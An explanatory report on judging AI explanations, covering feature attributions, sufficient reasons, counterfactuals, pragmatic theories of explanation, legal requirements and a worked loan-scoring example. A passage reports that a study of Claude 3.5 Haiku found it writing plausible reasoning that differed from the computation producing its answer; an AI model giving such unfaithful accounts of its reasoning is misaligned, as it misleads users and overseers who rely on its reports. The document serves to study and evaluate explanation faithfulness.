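# Judging whether an AI system's explanation is sufficient and efficient

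## What an explanation from an AI system is and when it is enough

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does in general. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A modern neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network approved one loan and refused another.

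An explanation is information that a person or a checking program receives about why a model produced an output or behaves as it does. Its user is whoever receives it, such as an engineer looking for a fault, a doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation, an auditor, or an applicant a bank has turned down.

Explanations of the same output can differ enormously in size. The bank can give its applicant one sentence. At the other extreme, Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that an engineer could print all of a network's weights and activations (the values its internal units take while it processes an input), or even record the computer's memory at every instruction. Such a record is true to the model in every detail, but they judge it neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for anything beyond trivial problems. More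 detail is therefore not always better, and someone has to decide how much is enough and how many resources it may use.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. For text, the inputs are words or pieces of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking task in which a model compares a claim with evidence, and the highest scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Scores for single words leave out the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence, which may matter more than either word alone. The Shapley value, a widely used attribution, averages an input's effect over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. It comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players.

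A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Researchers usually also require that the set contain nothing superfluous. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the example of a college-admission program that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has a previous application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His exam pass and work experience together are a sufficient reason for admitting him, because he would still get in if everything else about him changed. His exam pass and earlier application are another sufficient reason. A decision can have many sufficient reasons of different sizes, which is why *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest.

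A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is told that the bank refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that she would have got it if she earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about her, without describing how the model works internally.

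A sufficient reason, which identifies input values that guarantee the output, can look like a counterfactual, which identifies changes that would alter it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares the two on a model with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if the third input is 1, or if the first two both are. When the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the output is 0. The only sufficient reason consists of the second and third inputs together, since both must stay at 0 to guarantee that output. A counterfactual needs to change only one of them to 1.

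Language models, which produce text, can write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like a ready-made explanation of the answer. For instance, a model working on a competition geometry problem may write that it could have placed point A wrongly, and then find a sign error in the coordinates.

A mechanistic explanation describes how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such explanations in its study of the internal circuits of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the study found cases in which the model wrote a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer, although a different computation had produced that answer. The mismatch was visible in a map of which internal parts influenced which but not in the text, so a user who received only the written reasoning would have had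 a readable but wrong explanation.

### Enough for the output and enough for the user

That case shows why we need to separate two senses of "enough". An explanation is sufficient for the output if it includes enough of the factors the model used to determine, or nearly determine, what the output will be. This depends only on the explanation and the model, so for a sufficient reason, a program can in principle check it without consulting anyone, by holding the named inputs fixed and testing whether any values of the other inputs change the output. An explanation is sufficient for the user if it enables a particular user to do the task she wanted it for. This depends on the person and the task, so it can't be checked from the model alone.

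An explanation can be sufficient in one of these senses but not the other. The printout of all weights and activations contains everything that determined the output, but hardly any user could use it. The sentence about the £45,000 salary may be all an applicant needs to plan her next application, but it is not sufficient for the output, because it does not guarantee that an income of £30,000 leads to refusal whatever else the application contains.

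An explanation can help its users even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that colours the supposedly important words in a text. It colours random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the coloured words more convincing, so they accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve, although the colours have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A hypothetical case shows only that this can happen. But Jacovi and Goldberg add that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect, and such a correlation could arise without anyone designing it.

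They worry most about users who mistake a convincing explanation for the model's real grounds. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of it, may be worse off than a judge who reads only the prediction. Sun therefore distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it appears coherent and understandable to people) from its agreement with the model and from its utility (whether it helps users achieve their goals). An explanation may be plausible without agreeing with the model or helping users.

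Readers are most likely to forget this with written reasoning, because it is fluent and seems to show each step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps mattered. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Two steps from the geometry problem read almost alike. In one, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and would check again, and the chance of reaching the original answer did not change. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

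Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify, from the text alone, which steps mattered. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Most of this evidence comes from small models on mathematics problems, so the gap may differ for larger models or other kinds of problems. Still, a user can follow every line of such a text without knowing which lines the answer depended on.

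### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

An explanation can differ from the model by including something false or by leaving something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from formal logic to distinguish these problems. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of what the model did the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

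Their experiment shows how a designer can lower soundness and completeness separately. They built a music recommender that found 15 listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs with 100 decision trees, which are branching series of questions about features such as tempo. They lowered soundness by explaining the choice of songs with a tree that used a single feature. They had trained this tree to imitate the recommender's choices, but the recommender never used it. They lowered completeness by showing only five of the 15 listeners and leaving out the overview of how the parts worked together, while keeping the rest of the explanation true.

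Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model did, and it covers both soundness and completeness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it must be a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the two diverge. They would prefer researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a region of inputs.

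An explanation can be sufficient for the output without being complete. Greg's exam pass and work experience cover only part of the admission rule, but they are enough to determine his result. Darwiche and Hirth use the term "complete reason" for all of a decision's sufficient reasons joined by "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. Even this leaves out the part of the rule about high grades, because Greg does not have them.

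Usage also varies between papers. *Why Not?* (2026), which concerns explanations from mission-planning software, divides faithfulness into soundness, completeness and minimality. An explanation of why a plan is impossible is complete if the constraints it lists are together enough to prove the impossibility, which is close to what sufficiency for the output means in this report. The explanation is minimal if no smaller selection of those constraints would be enough.

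### What an explanation costs

Producing an explanation takes processing time, money or model runs, and reading it takes a user's time and mental effort. Kulesza and colleagues observe that taking in information uses attention, and a user's attention is limited.

An explanation that takes little computation to produce can still take a long time to read. Printing the weights of a network requires almost no computation, since the numbers already exist, but no one could read them all. Exact Shapley values are quick to read but can take a lot of computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the calculation generally needs 2<sup>d</sup> evaluations for d inputs, because it has to consider every possible subset of them. With 20 inputs, that is more than a million evaluations to produce a list of 20 numbers. Checking written reasoning by the method of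 Du and colleagues also takes a lot of computation. They ran 50 continuations from each step, so a response of 100 steps needs about 5,000.

Research on evaluation has produced more kinds of measures for faithfulness than for efficiency. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collects 362 publications that propose automatic measures of explanation quality and sorts the measures into 41 groups. It lists parsimony, which is keeping the explanation concise, separately from efficiency, which is computing it quickly and broadly. Eighteen groups directly measure fidelity, the paper's word for faithfulness, and only one measures efficiency, using execution time. The imbalance is partly because execution time is easy to measure, while there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

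In the theory of Shapley values, "efficiency" means only that the contributions add up to the total, which for a model is usually the difference between its output and a baseline output. It does not refer to speed or brevity. Sarpong and Commey also call this property "completeness", although an attribution can have it and still leave out most of what the model did.

An attribution is called "efficient" if its contributions add up to the change in output from a baseline, but different baselines can give different efficient attributions. For example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, outputs 1. Measured from a baseline where both inputs are 0, the contributions are ½ and ½. Measured from a baseline where the first input is already 1 and the second is 0, they are 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so both are efficient. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) nevertheless treats adding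 up as the critical property for an attribution, because it ties the numbers to the prediction being explained. That is a good reason to want the property, but it does not show that the explanation is worth the resources it takes.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use "efficient" in another sense. They call a language model's reasoning efficient when it relies mainly on steps that lead to the answer and little on side paths. The length of the text does not determine whether reasoning is efficient in this sense. Written reasoning can be faithful but inefficient if the model really did follow a side path, and efficient but unfaithful if the steps that lead to the answer depend on something the text does not disclose.

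### A refused loan

A small invented case brings these distinctions together. A bank's program gives each applicant a score from four inputs, each of which is 1 if the statement is true of the applicant and 0 if it is not:

score = 3 × no past default + 2 × steady income + 1 × long account history + 1 × low debt

The program approves the loan if the score is 5 or more. One applicant has never defaulted and has low debt, but she lacks a steady income and a long account history.

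| Input | Weight | Her value | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past default | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Steady income | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Long account history | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 |

She scores 4, and the bank refuses her. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

- **One reason.** You do not have a steady income.
- **Two reasons.** You do not have a steady income, and you do not have a long account history.
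- **The whole formula.** The bank gives her the four inputs, their weights, her own values and the threshold of 5.

Nothing in these explanations is false, so they are equally sound. They differ in completeness and slightly in the effort they take to read. The example is simpler than real life in that the whole model fits on one line. For a neural network, the counterpart of the third explanation would be a printout of the weights.

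The applicant wants to know what she could change before she applies again. The bank's engineer wants to know whether the program computes the score the bank intended. An auditor has to judge how the rule applies to everyone, including people with a past default, and this refusal reveals very little about them. Is one reason enough for the applicant, or does she need both? Would either version help the engineer? Would the whole formula be enough for the audit?

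## Stating what the user must be able to do with the explanation

Answering those questions requires knowing what the applicant, the engineer and the auditor must be able to do after reading the explanation. Philosophers studied how explanations depend on their audience long before machine learning, and a recent theory expresses that dependence as a formula.

### Explanations as answers to someone's question

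Pragmatic theories treat an explanation as an act of communication, usually an answer to a "why?" question, and judge it by the needs of the person who asked. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses the main versions before presenting its own.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question contrasts what happened with a set of alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not somebody else, or why he ate the apple and not something else. The refused applicant's question is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose her neighbour has never defaulted and has a steady income, but also has a short account history and high debt. He scores 5 and gets his loan. If she asks why the bank didn't approve her, the answer should include both her lack of a steady income and her short account history. If she asks why it refused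 her but approved him, the answer should leave out the account history, because his is short too.

Van Fraassen also held that context determines which factors are relevant. In an example he took from Norwood Russell Hanson, four people explain a death on the road. The physician blames multiple haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a faulty brake and the planner some tall shrubbery at the turning. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on relevance, so anything could explain anything, given a suitable choice of what counts as relevant. Harding and colleagues answer that the facts do set limits, because all four people describe parts of one network of causes and differ only in which part their listeners need. A jury has to judge the driver, for example, while engineers have to design the next carriage.

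In Peter Gärdenfors's account, an explanation supplies information that would have made the fact less surprising beforehand, so whether it works depends on what the listener already believes. If Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, "I was just in Rome" is a good answer if he assumes Rome was sunny, but a poor one if he knows it rained there all week or already knew about the trip.

An explanation must do more than reduce surprise, because irrelevant facts can reduce it too. Salmon imagined a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that men cannot become pregnant, will be less surprised by the outcome after hearing about the pills, even though they had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that many people in her postcode default may be less surprised that an AI program refused her, even if the program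 never used her postcode.

Peter Achinstein uses the term "illocutionary evaluation" for judging an explanation as an act of communication. Harding and colleagues adopt that approach but also require the explanation to cite a real cause.

### A formula for how much an explanation helps

In their model, the listener already knows the fact he is asking about. He is unsure which causal situation produced it, and he assigns each possible situation a probability. These probabilities are his prior beliefs. He also has a decision problem, which consists of a set of actions and a reward for each action in each situation. When he hears "because X", he rules out every situation in which X was not a cause and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Then he acts. The goodness of the explanation is the difference it makes to his reward:

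goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In symbols, this is Σ P(a | m) × R(a) − Σ P(a) × R(a), where m is the explanation and a runs over the actions open to the listener. P(a | m) is the probability that he takes an action after hearing the explanation, and P(a) is the probability that he takes it without hearing the explanation. R(a) is the value of the action to him in the actual situation, whatever he believes. If the goodness is negative, the speaker would have done better to stay silent.

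Harding and colleagues work through a case in which a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, also has a thatched roof. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely, and he has to decide whether to replace his roof.

| What caused the fire | Reward if Bob replaces his roof | Reward if he keeps it |
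|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | 0 | −1 |
| Drought alone | 0 | 1 |
| Thatch and drought, both needed | 0 | −1 |
| Thatch or drought, either enough | 0 | −1 |

In fact, the fire needed both the drought and the thatched roof. Alice knows this but can give only one cause. If she says "because the roof was thatched", Bob rules out drought as the sole cause, and if she says "because there was a drought", he rules out thatch as the sole cause. Either answer raises the probability he gives to the truth from 1/4 to 1/3, so the two are equally informative. The answer about the roof is more useful because only it rules out the one possibility in which keeping the roof would bring a positive reward. It lowers the expected reward of keeping the roof from −1/2 to −1, while the answer about the drought raises it to −1/3.

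The model allows for imperfect choices. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward), so a listener with a higher β picks the action with the highest expected reward more reliably. If β = 1 and Bob takes Alice's words at face value, he replaces his roof about 62% of the time when she says nothing, 73% after the answer about the roof and 58% after the answer about the drought. His true reward is 1 lower if he keeps the roof, so compared with silence, the answer about the roof is worth about +0.11 and the answer about the drought, though true, about −0.04.

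If Bob always picked the action that looked better, he would replace his roof whatever Alice said, even if she said nothing. Neither answer would be worth anything, since neither would change what he did. But suppose he starts out 70% sure that drought alone caused the fire and gives each of the other possibilities 10%. Keeping the roof now seems worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so without an explanation he keeps it and loses 1. The answer about the drought does not change his decision. The answer about the roof leads him to replace it and get 0, so the goodness of that answer is 0 − (−1) = 1. The value of the same true answer can therefore differ between listeners who face the same decision, because it depends on what they already believe.

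The goodness formula has no penalty for length. Effort matters when the speaker chooses what to say, because she compares messages by their usefulness minus her effort in producing them and the listener's effort in understanding them. Alice could tell Bob that the fire needed both the thatch and the drought, which is more informative but does not improve his decision. She should therefore prefer the shorter answer if the longer one takes any extra effort.

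Sometimes the longer answer is worth giving. In another of their examples, both of Bob's roommates have drunk his milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. Confronting both is worth 1 to him, and confronting only one is worth 0. If he initially thought all three possible explanations were equally likely and Alice names only Charlie, he can't tell whether to confront Charlie alone or both roommates, so he gets 1/2 on average. Adding the second name is therefore worth half a point, and Alice should leave it out only if the burden of including it is greater than that.

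Goodness corresponds closely to sufficiency for the user. By subtracting cost, the speaker can judge whether more detail is worth giving, and her two kinds of effort correspond to the AI system's computation and the user's reading. However, the model treats cost as a single number in the same units as the reward. It does not specify how to convert a minute of reading or an hour of processor time into those units, so whoever applies the model has to choose the conversion.

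### What users infer from an omission

Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Harding and colleagues describe a case in which Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice, who has time to mention only one thing, says, "Because you were late." Bob reasons that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he rightly apologises only for being late. To capture this, the goodness formula uses a listener who considers why the speaker chose her words.

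The same reasoning can mislead the loan applicant. If she reads only "You do not have a steady income", she may conclude that her short account history did no harm, but a long one would have raised her score from 4 to 5 and got her the loan. The bank's statement is true, but she draws a false conclusion from it because she assumes the bank is trying to be as helpful as Alice.

### When the user's task is unknown

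A speaker often does not know what the listener has to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a general-purpose task called a manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would reverse the outcome, across all the circumstances that might have held. Suppose that thatch is rarer than drought. If a fire needs both, changing the thatch makes a difference whenever there is a drought, which is often, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough, the speaker should mention the drought. In experiments, people also prefer the unusual cause when an outcome needs both and the usual one when either is enough, which supports the model as a description of ordinary explanation.

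For a particular user, the manipulation game is a poor substitute for a stated task. The loan program has four inputs, so each can be changed under eight combinations of the other three. Changing whether the applicant has a past default reverses the decision in five of the eight, changing steady income reverses it in three, and changing account history or debt reverses it in one each. If all combinations are equally common, the default record is the most useful input to know about by the game's measure, but our applicant already has full points for it and cannot improve on it.

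The model also assumes that the speaker knows the true causes and wants only to help. But a bank has interests of its own, and a program that writes explanations may have no access to what the AI system computed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose coloured words improved users' decisions without being true. The subtraction alone would give those words a positive score. Harding and colleagues avoid this by counting "because X" as true only where X was a cause. Anyone who applies their formula to AI explanations needs to check separately that the explanation is sound.

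### The view that communication is peripheral

Other philosophers think that usefulness to a listener has little to do with what an explanation is. Harding and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who wrote in 2008 that a philosopher must see past scientists' habits of communication to the explanatory facts. He compared studying those habits to studying how the atmosphere distorts an astronomer's view of the stars. On this view, the thatch and the drought explain the fire no matter who asks, and Bob's worries about his own roof affect only which of the two Alice mentions.

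Harding and colleagues reply that many recognised features of a good explanation follow from the aim of helping a listener, so a theory doesn't need to add them as separate rules. One is the right level of generality. A pigeon that pecks at anything red has pecked at a scarlet target, and Bob wants to buy more targets that it will peck at. "Because it is red" is a better explanation than "because it is scarlet", since the second would lead him to buy only scarlet targets. Their model also produces a preference for new information and, through its cost term, for brevity.

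This shows that usefulness can account for these preferences. A theory of explanatory facts might also account for them, and the model itself relies on such facts, since it takes the true causes as given. For an AI developer, the practical question is whether an output has one best explanation, which the developer could work out once and shorten for each reader. The pigeon example suggests it doesn't, because if Bob wanted only scarlet targets, he would lose nothing by hearing "scarlet". But Alice has to know the whole situation before she can choose what to tell him. An accurate record of what the AI system did is therefore useful on either view, because the developer can choose from it what to tell each reader.

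### Tasks and the questions that go with them

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) lists the kinds of question a system may need to answer. They include "why?", "why not?", "what if?" (what would the system do in a different situation?), "how to be?" (what changes to the inputs would produce a given outcome?) and "how to still be?" (what changes would leave the outcome as it is?). These questions mostly concern particular cases, but the scoresheet also covers how the system works in general and how well it performs.

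They advise assessors to identify the users and their goals before filling anything in, because they can't otherwise judge whether the information is adequate. An elderly person with a robot helper at home needs to know less about its workings and limits than the agency that certifies such robots does.

The transparency standard IEEE P7001 sorts requirements by type of person: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately avoid this, citing interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people take on different roles at different times, including roles that are not officially theirs. Sorting by task avoids this problem because one person can have several tasks. The table matches common tasks with the scoresheet's questions.

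| Task | Typical user | Main kinds of question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | Engineer | Why? Why not? What if? | Does the program add up the points as the bank intended? |
| Supervise | Loan officer | Why? What if? | Should I overrule this refusal? |
| Contest | Refused applicant | Why? How to be? | Which facts about me counted, and are they correct? |
| Audit | Auditor | How does it work? How well? What if? | Can anyone with a past default get a loan? |
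| Learn | Trainee | How does it work? How to still be? | Which changes would not affect an approval? |

A system can answer all these kinds of question and still fail its users. When Winikoff and colleagues applied their scoresheet to ChatGPT as a travel adviser, it could answer a surprisingly wide range of questions, but they found no information on whether its answers reflected its actual reasons. A service robot's planning system kept a log that supported reliable answers to many questions, but developers had to extract each answer by hand. Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet so far, so nobody knows whether independent assessors would fill it in the same way.

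Sheh and Monteath classify what a task requires of an explanation along three dimensions. Source is where the information comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from something that observed the decision from outside. Depth is how far back the explanation goes. It may only name the inputs that mattered, or describe how the model used them, or also cover how training and background knowledge produced the model. Scope is whether the explanation justifies particular decisions or teaches someone how the system behaves more generally.

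Suppose an image-recognition system on an autonomous military machine mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that influenced the classification might show the people in charge what went wrong in that image. To find out where else the system will make the same mistake, they need to know how its training led to the error. Sheh and Monteath therefore require an introspective source and the greatest depth for accident investigations and legal compliance.

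They are less strict about a service robot whose behaviour has surprised someone. They think an explanation that is easy to accept may be better for that user than a true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour wherever she is likely to see it. This could be reasonable when she only wants to get along with the robot, but she may later rely on the same explanation in an unfamiliar situation. It would not be acceptable for a bank to explain a refusal this way, because an applicant who disputes a made-up reason wastes her time.

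### Turning a task into a written pass condition

A task such as "understand the decision" is too vague to test, because two assessors could disagree about whether a user had done it. A pass condition states what a particular user must do after reading the explanation, with what materials, how accurately and in how much time. The developer should write it before seeing any candidate explanation, so that nobody can adjust it to suit an explanation they prefer.

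The goodness formula subtracts what the listener would have achieved without the explanation, which suggests that a pass condition should also be one that comparable users usually fail without it. If most applicants could already guess what to change, their success would not show that the explanation had helped.

The following conditions fit the loan example. The time limits and success rates are invented, and a bank would have to set its own based on the stakes and on tests with real users.

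| User and task | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Applicant, planning a new application | Within two minutes, she names every single change that would have led to approval, and no change that would not. |
| Applicant, contesting the refusal | She lists the facts about her that the program used and points out any that the bank has recorded wrongly. |
| Loan officer, supervising | Among 20 refusals, five of which result from a wrong input, he finds at least four of the five and overrules no correct refusal. |
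| Engineer, debugging | With the bank's intended rule beside her, she finds the wrong weight or threshold in at least nine of ten faulty copies of the program within half an hour. |
| Auditor, checking the rule | He predicts the decision for all 16 possible combinations of inputs and identifies any input that can prevent approval by itself. |
| Trainee, learning | After studying ten explained decisions, he correctly predicts at least nine of ten new ones without help. |

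The applicant who is planning ahead should be able to name two changes. A steady income would have raised her score to 6, and a long account history would have raised it to 5. The explanation with one reason fails because it leaves out the account history. The explanation with two reasons mentions both but does not make clear that either would have been enough, so she may think she needs both. The whole formula contains the answer, but she has to do the sums herself within two minutes. A better explanation than any of the three is "Either a steady income or a long account history would have been enough for approval." It takes no longer to read than the two reasons, and the bank would probably not have thought of it without writing down the task.

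For the engineer, suppose a programming error has set the weight for low debt to 0. The applicant's score is now 3, and the program still refuses her. Both short explanations could stay the same, so they would not reveal the error. The formula would reveal it, provided the bank takes the formula from the running program and not from its design documents.

The auditor can work out from the formula that the program refuses everyone who has ever defaulted, since an applicant with a past default can score at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. Neither short explanation suggests this. The program approves only five of the 16 combinations. The formula is therefore enough to meet the auditor's condition in the table. It would not be enough if he also had to judge whether refusing all these people is justified, because it doesn't show how the bank chose the weights or how well the score predicts repayment.

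### Pass conditions in European data protection law

The developer is not always free to choose the condition, because some laws specify who must receive an explanation and what it must enable that person to do. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people who are subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading interpretation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided on 27 February 2025.

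A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score indicating very good credit and told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive at least the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

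The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to enable the person to express her point of view on the decision and to contest it. She can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data.

The Court then ruled that a company can't just hand over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells her how far different data would have led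 to a different result. This wording is permissive, so a company can't assume that every counterfactual explanation will be sufficient.

Two sentences from the bank could be enough for the loan applicant to meet a condition of this kind: "We used your default record, your income, the length of your account history and your debt. Either a steady income or a long account history would have led to approval." If the bank also gives her the values it recorded, she can check each one and dispute any mistake. The bank's four-term formula might be simple enough that the Court's objection to complex formulas would not apply, but the objection would apply to a network with millions of weights.

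The judgment also requires the explanation to describe the system accurately. The Court held that, if the two results really differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and describe how it reached the result behind the refusal. It did not adopt the expert's plan for letting CK check the explanation against other people's scores. If a company believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found that a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, is incompatible with the GDPR.

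### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could apply when a loan officer looks at an applicant's score and refuses the loan.

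It is unclear whether a refused applicant can already rely on the right in Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act but left Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 has no separate starting date in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses to which Article 86 refers. These include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply, and the amending regulation does not resolve this.

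If a bank put its scoring program into service before the Act's high-risk rules start, those rules will generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

### US rules for lenders and clinical software

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no experiment for that figure, which is best treated as a regulator's judgement about reading effort. The advice only affects programs with more than four inputs, and it matters a great deal for a model with hundreds.

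The commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may just list "length of account history". Such a notice could satisfy the regulation and still fail the applicant's condition for planning ahead, because she cannot learn from it that a longer history would have been enough by itself.

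Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that gives recommendations to clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions for this exclusion, the developer must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

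The legal test concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, and it sets no success rate. A developer could turn it into a pass condition by giving clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, each with its stated basis and the patient's records. The explanations would pass if clinicians accepted nearly all the correct recommendations, rejected nearly all the incorrect ones, and could identify the evidence that decided each case. Fluent explanations would fail if they led clinicians to accept the incorrect recommendations too.

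## Checking that the explanation contains what the output depended on

A developer should check an explanation against the model before testing it on users. This saves users' time and catches errors that user tests can miss, because people sometimes do well with a false explanation. The check can be exact for a program as small as the bank's, but for a neural network, researchers usually have to estimate the result by changing parts of the input and running the model again.

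### Sufficient reasons, strict and probabilistic

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the definition of a sufficient reason as a formula. For a model f and an input x, a set S of inputs is a sufficient reason if the output stays the same when S keeps its values from x and the remaining inputs take any values z:

f(x<sub>S</sub>; z<sub>rest</sub>) = f(x) for every z

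The refused applicant's lack of a steady income and short account history are together a sufficient reason for the refusal. Nobody with those two values can score more than 3 + 1 = 4, so the program refuses them all. Neither fact is enough by itself, because an applicant without a steady income can still score 5, and one with a short account history can still score 6.

Researchers usually look for a minimal sufficient reason, but "minimal" has two meanings. A subset-minimal reason has no smaller sufficient reason inside it. A cardinally minimal reason has the fewest inputs of all the sufficient reasons for that output. For example, an applicant with all four factors in his favour scores 7. His clean default record and steady income are enough to guarantee approval. So are his clean record, long account history and low debt, since 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The second reason is subset-minimal, because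 approval is no longer guaranteed if any of its three inputs is removed. It is not cardinally minimal, because the first reason has only two inputs.

A guarantee that covers every possible input can force an explanation to include facts that matter only in rare combinations. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that critics find the resulting explanations too large to be informative, so many researchers now use a probabilistic version. It keeps the inputs in S at their values, draws the others from a chosen distribution, and requires the output to stay the same with at least probability δ:

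Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> ) ≥ δ

Setting δ to 1 restores the strict definition. The notation varies between papers. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) writes the threshold as 1 − δ, so a 95% threshold there is δ = 0.05 instead of δ = 0.95.

### The loan refusal at two thresholds

Suppose each of the bank's four inputs is equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the others. The 16 combinations are then equally likely, so we can calculate the probabilities by counting combinations.

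| What the bank keeps at the applicant's values | Combinations left | Refusals among them | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 11 | 68.75% |
| No steady income | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Short account history | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 100% |

With a threshold of 85%, "You do not have a steady income" is enough, but at 95% the bank has to give both reasons. The top row matters when choosing the threshold, because the program refuses most applicants anyway. At 65%, the bank could pass the check without giving any reason.

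The 12.5% that the single reason leaves open is one combination out of eight, in which the applicant has no past default, a long account history and low debt. Our applicant meets all of these conditions except the long account history, which the single reason doesn't mention. An explanation can therefore score well across all possible applicants and still omit what matters most to the person reading it.

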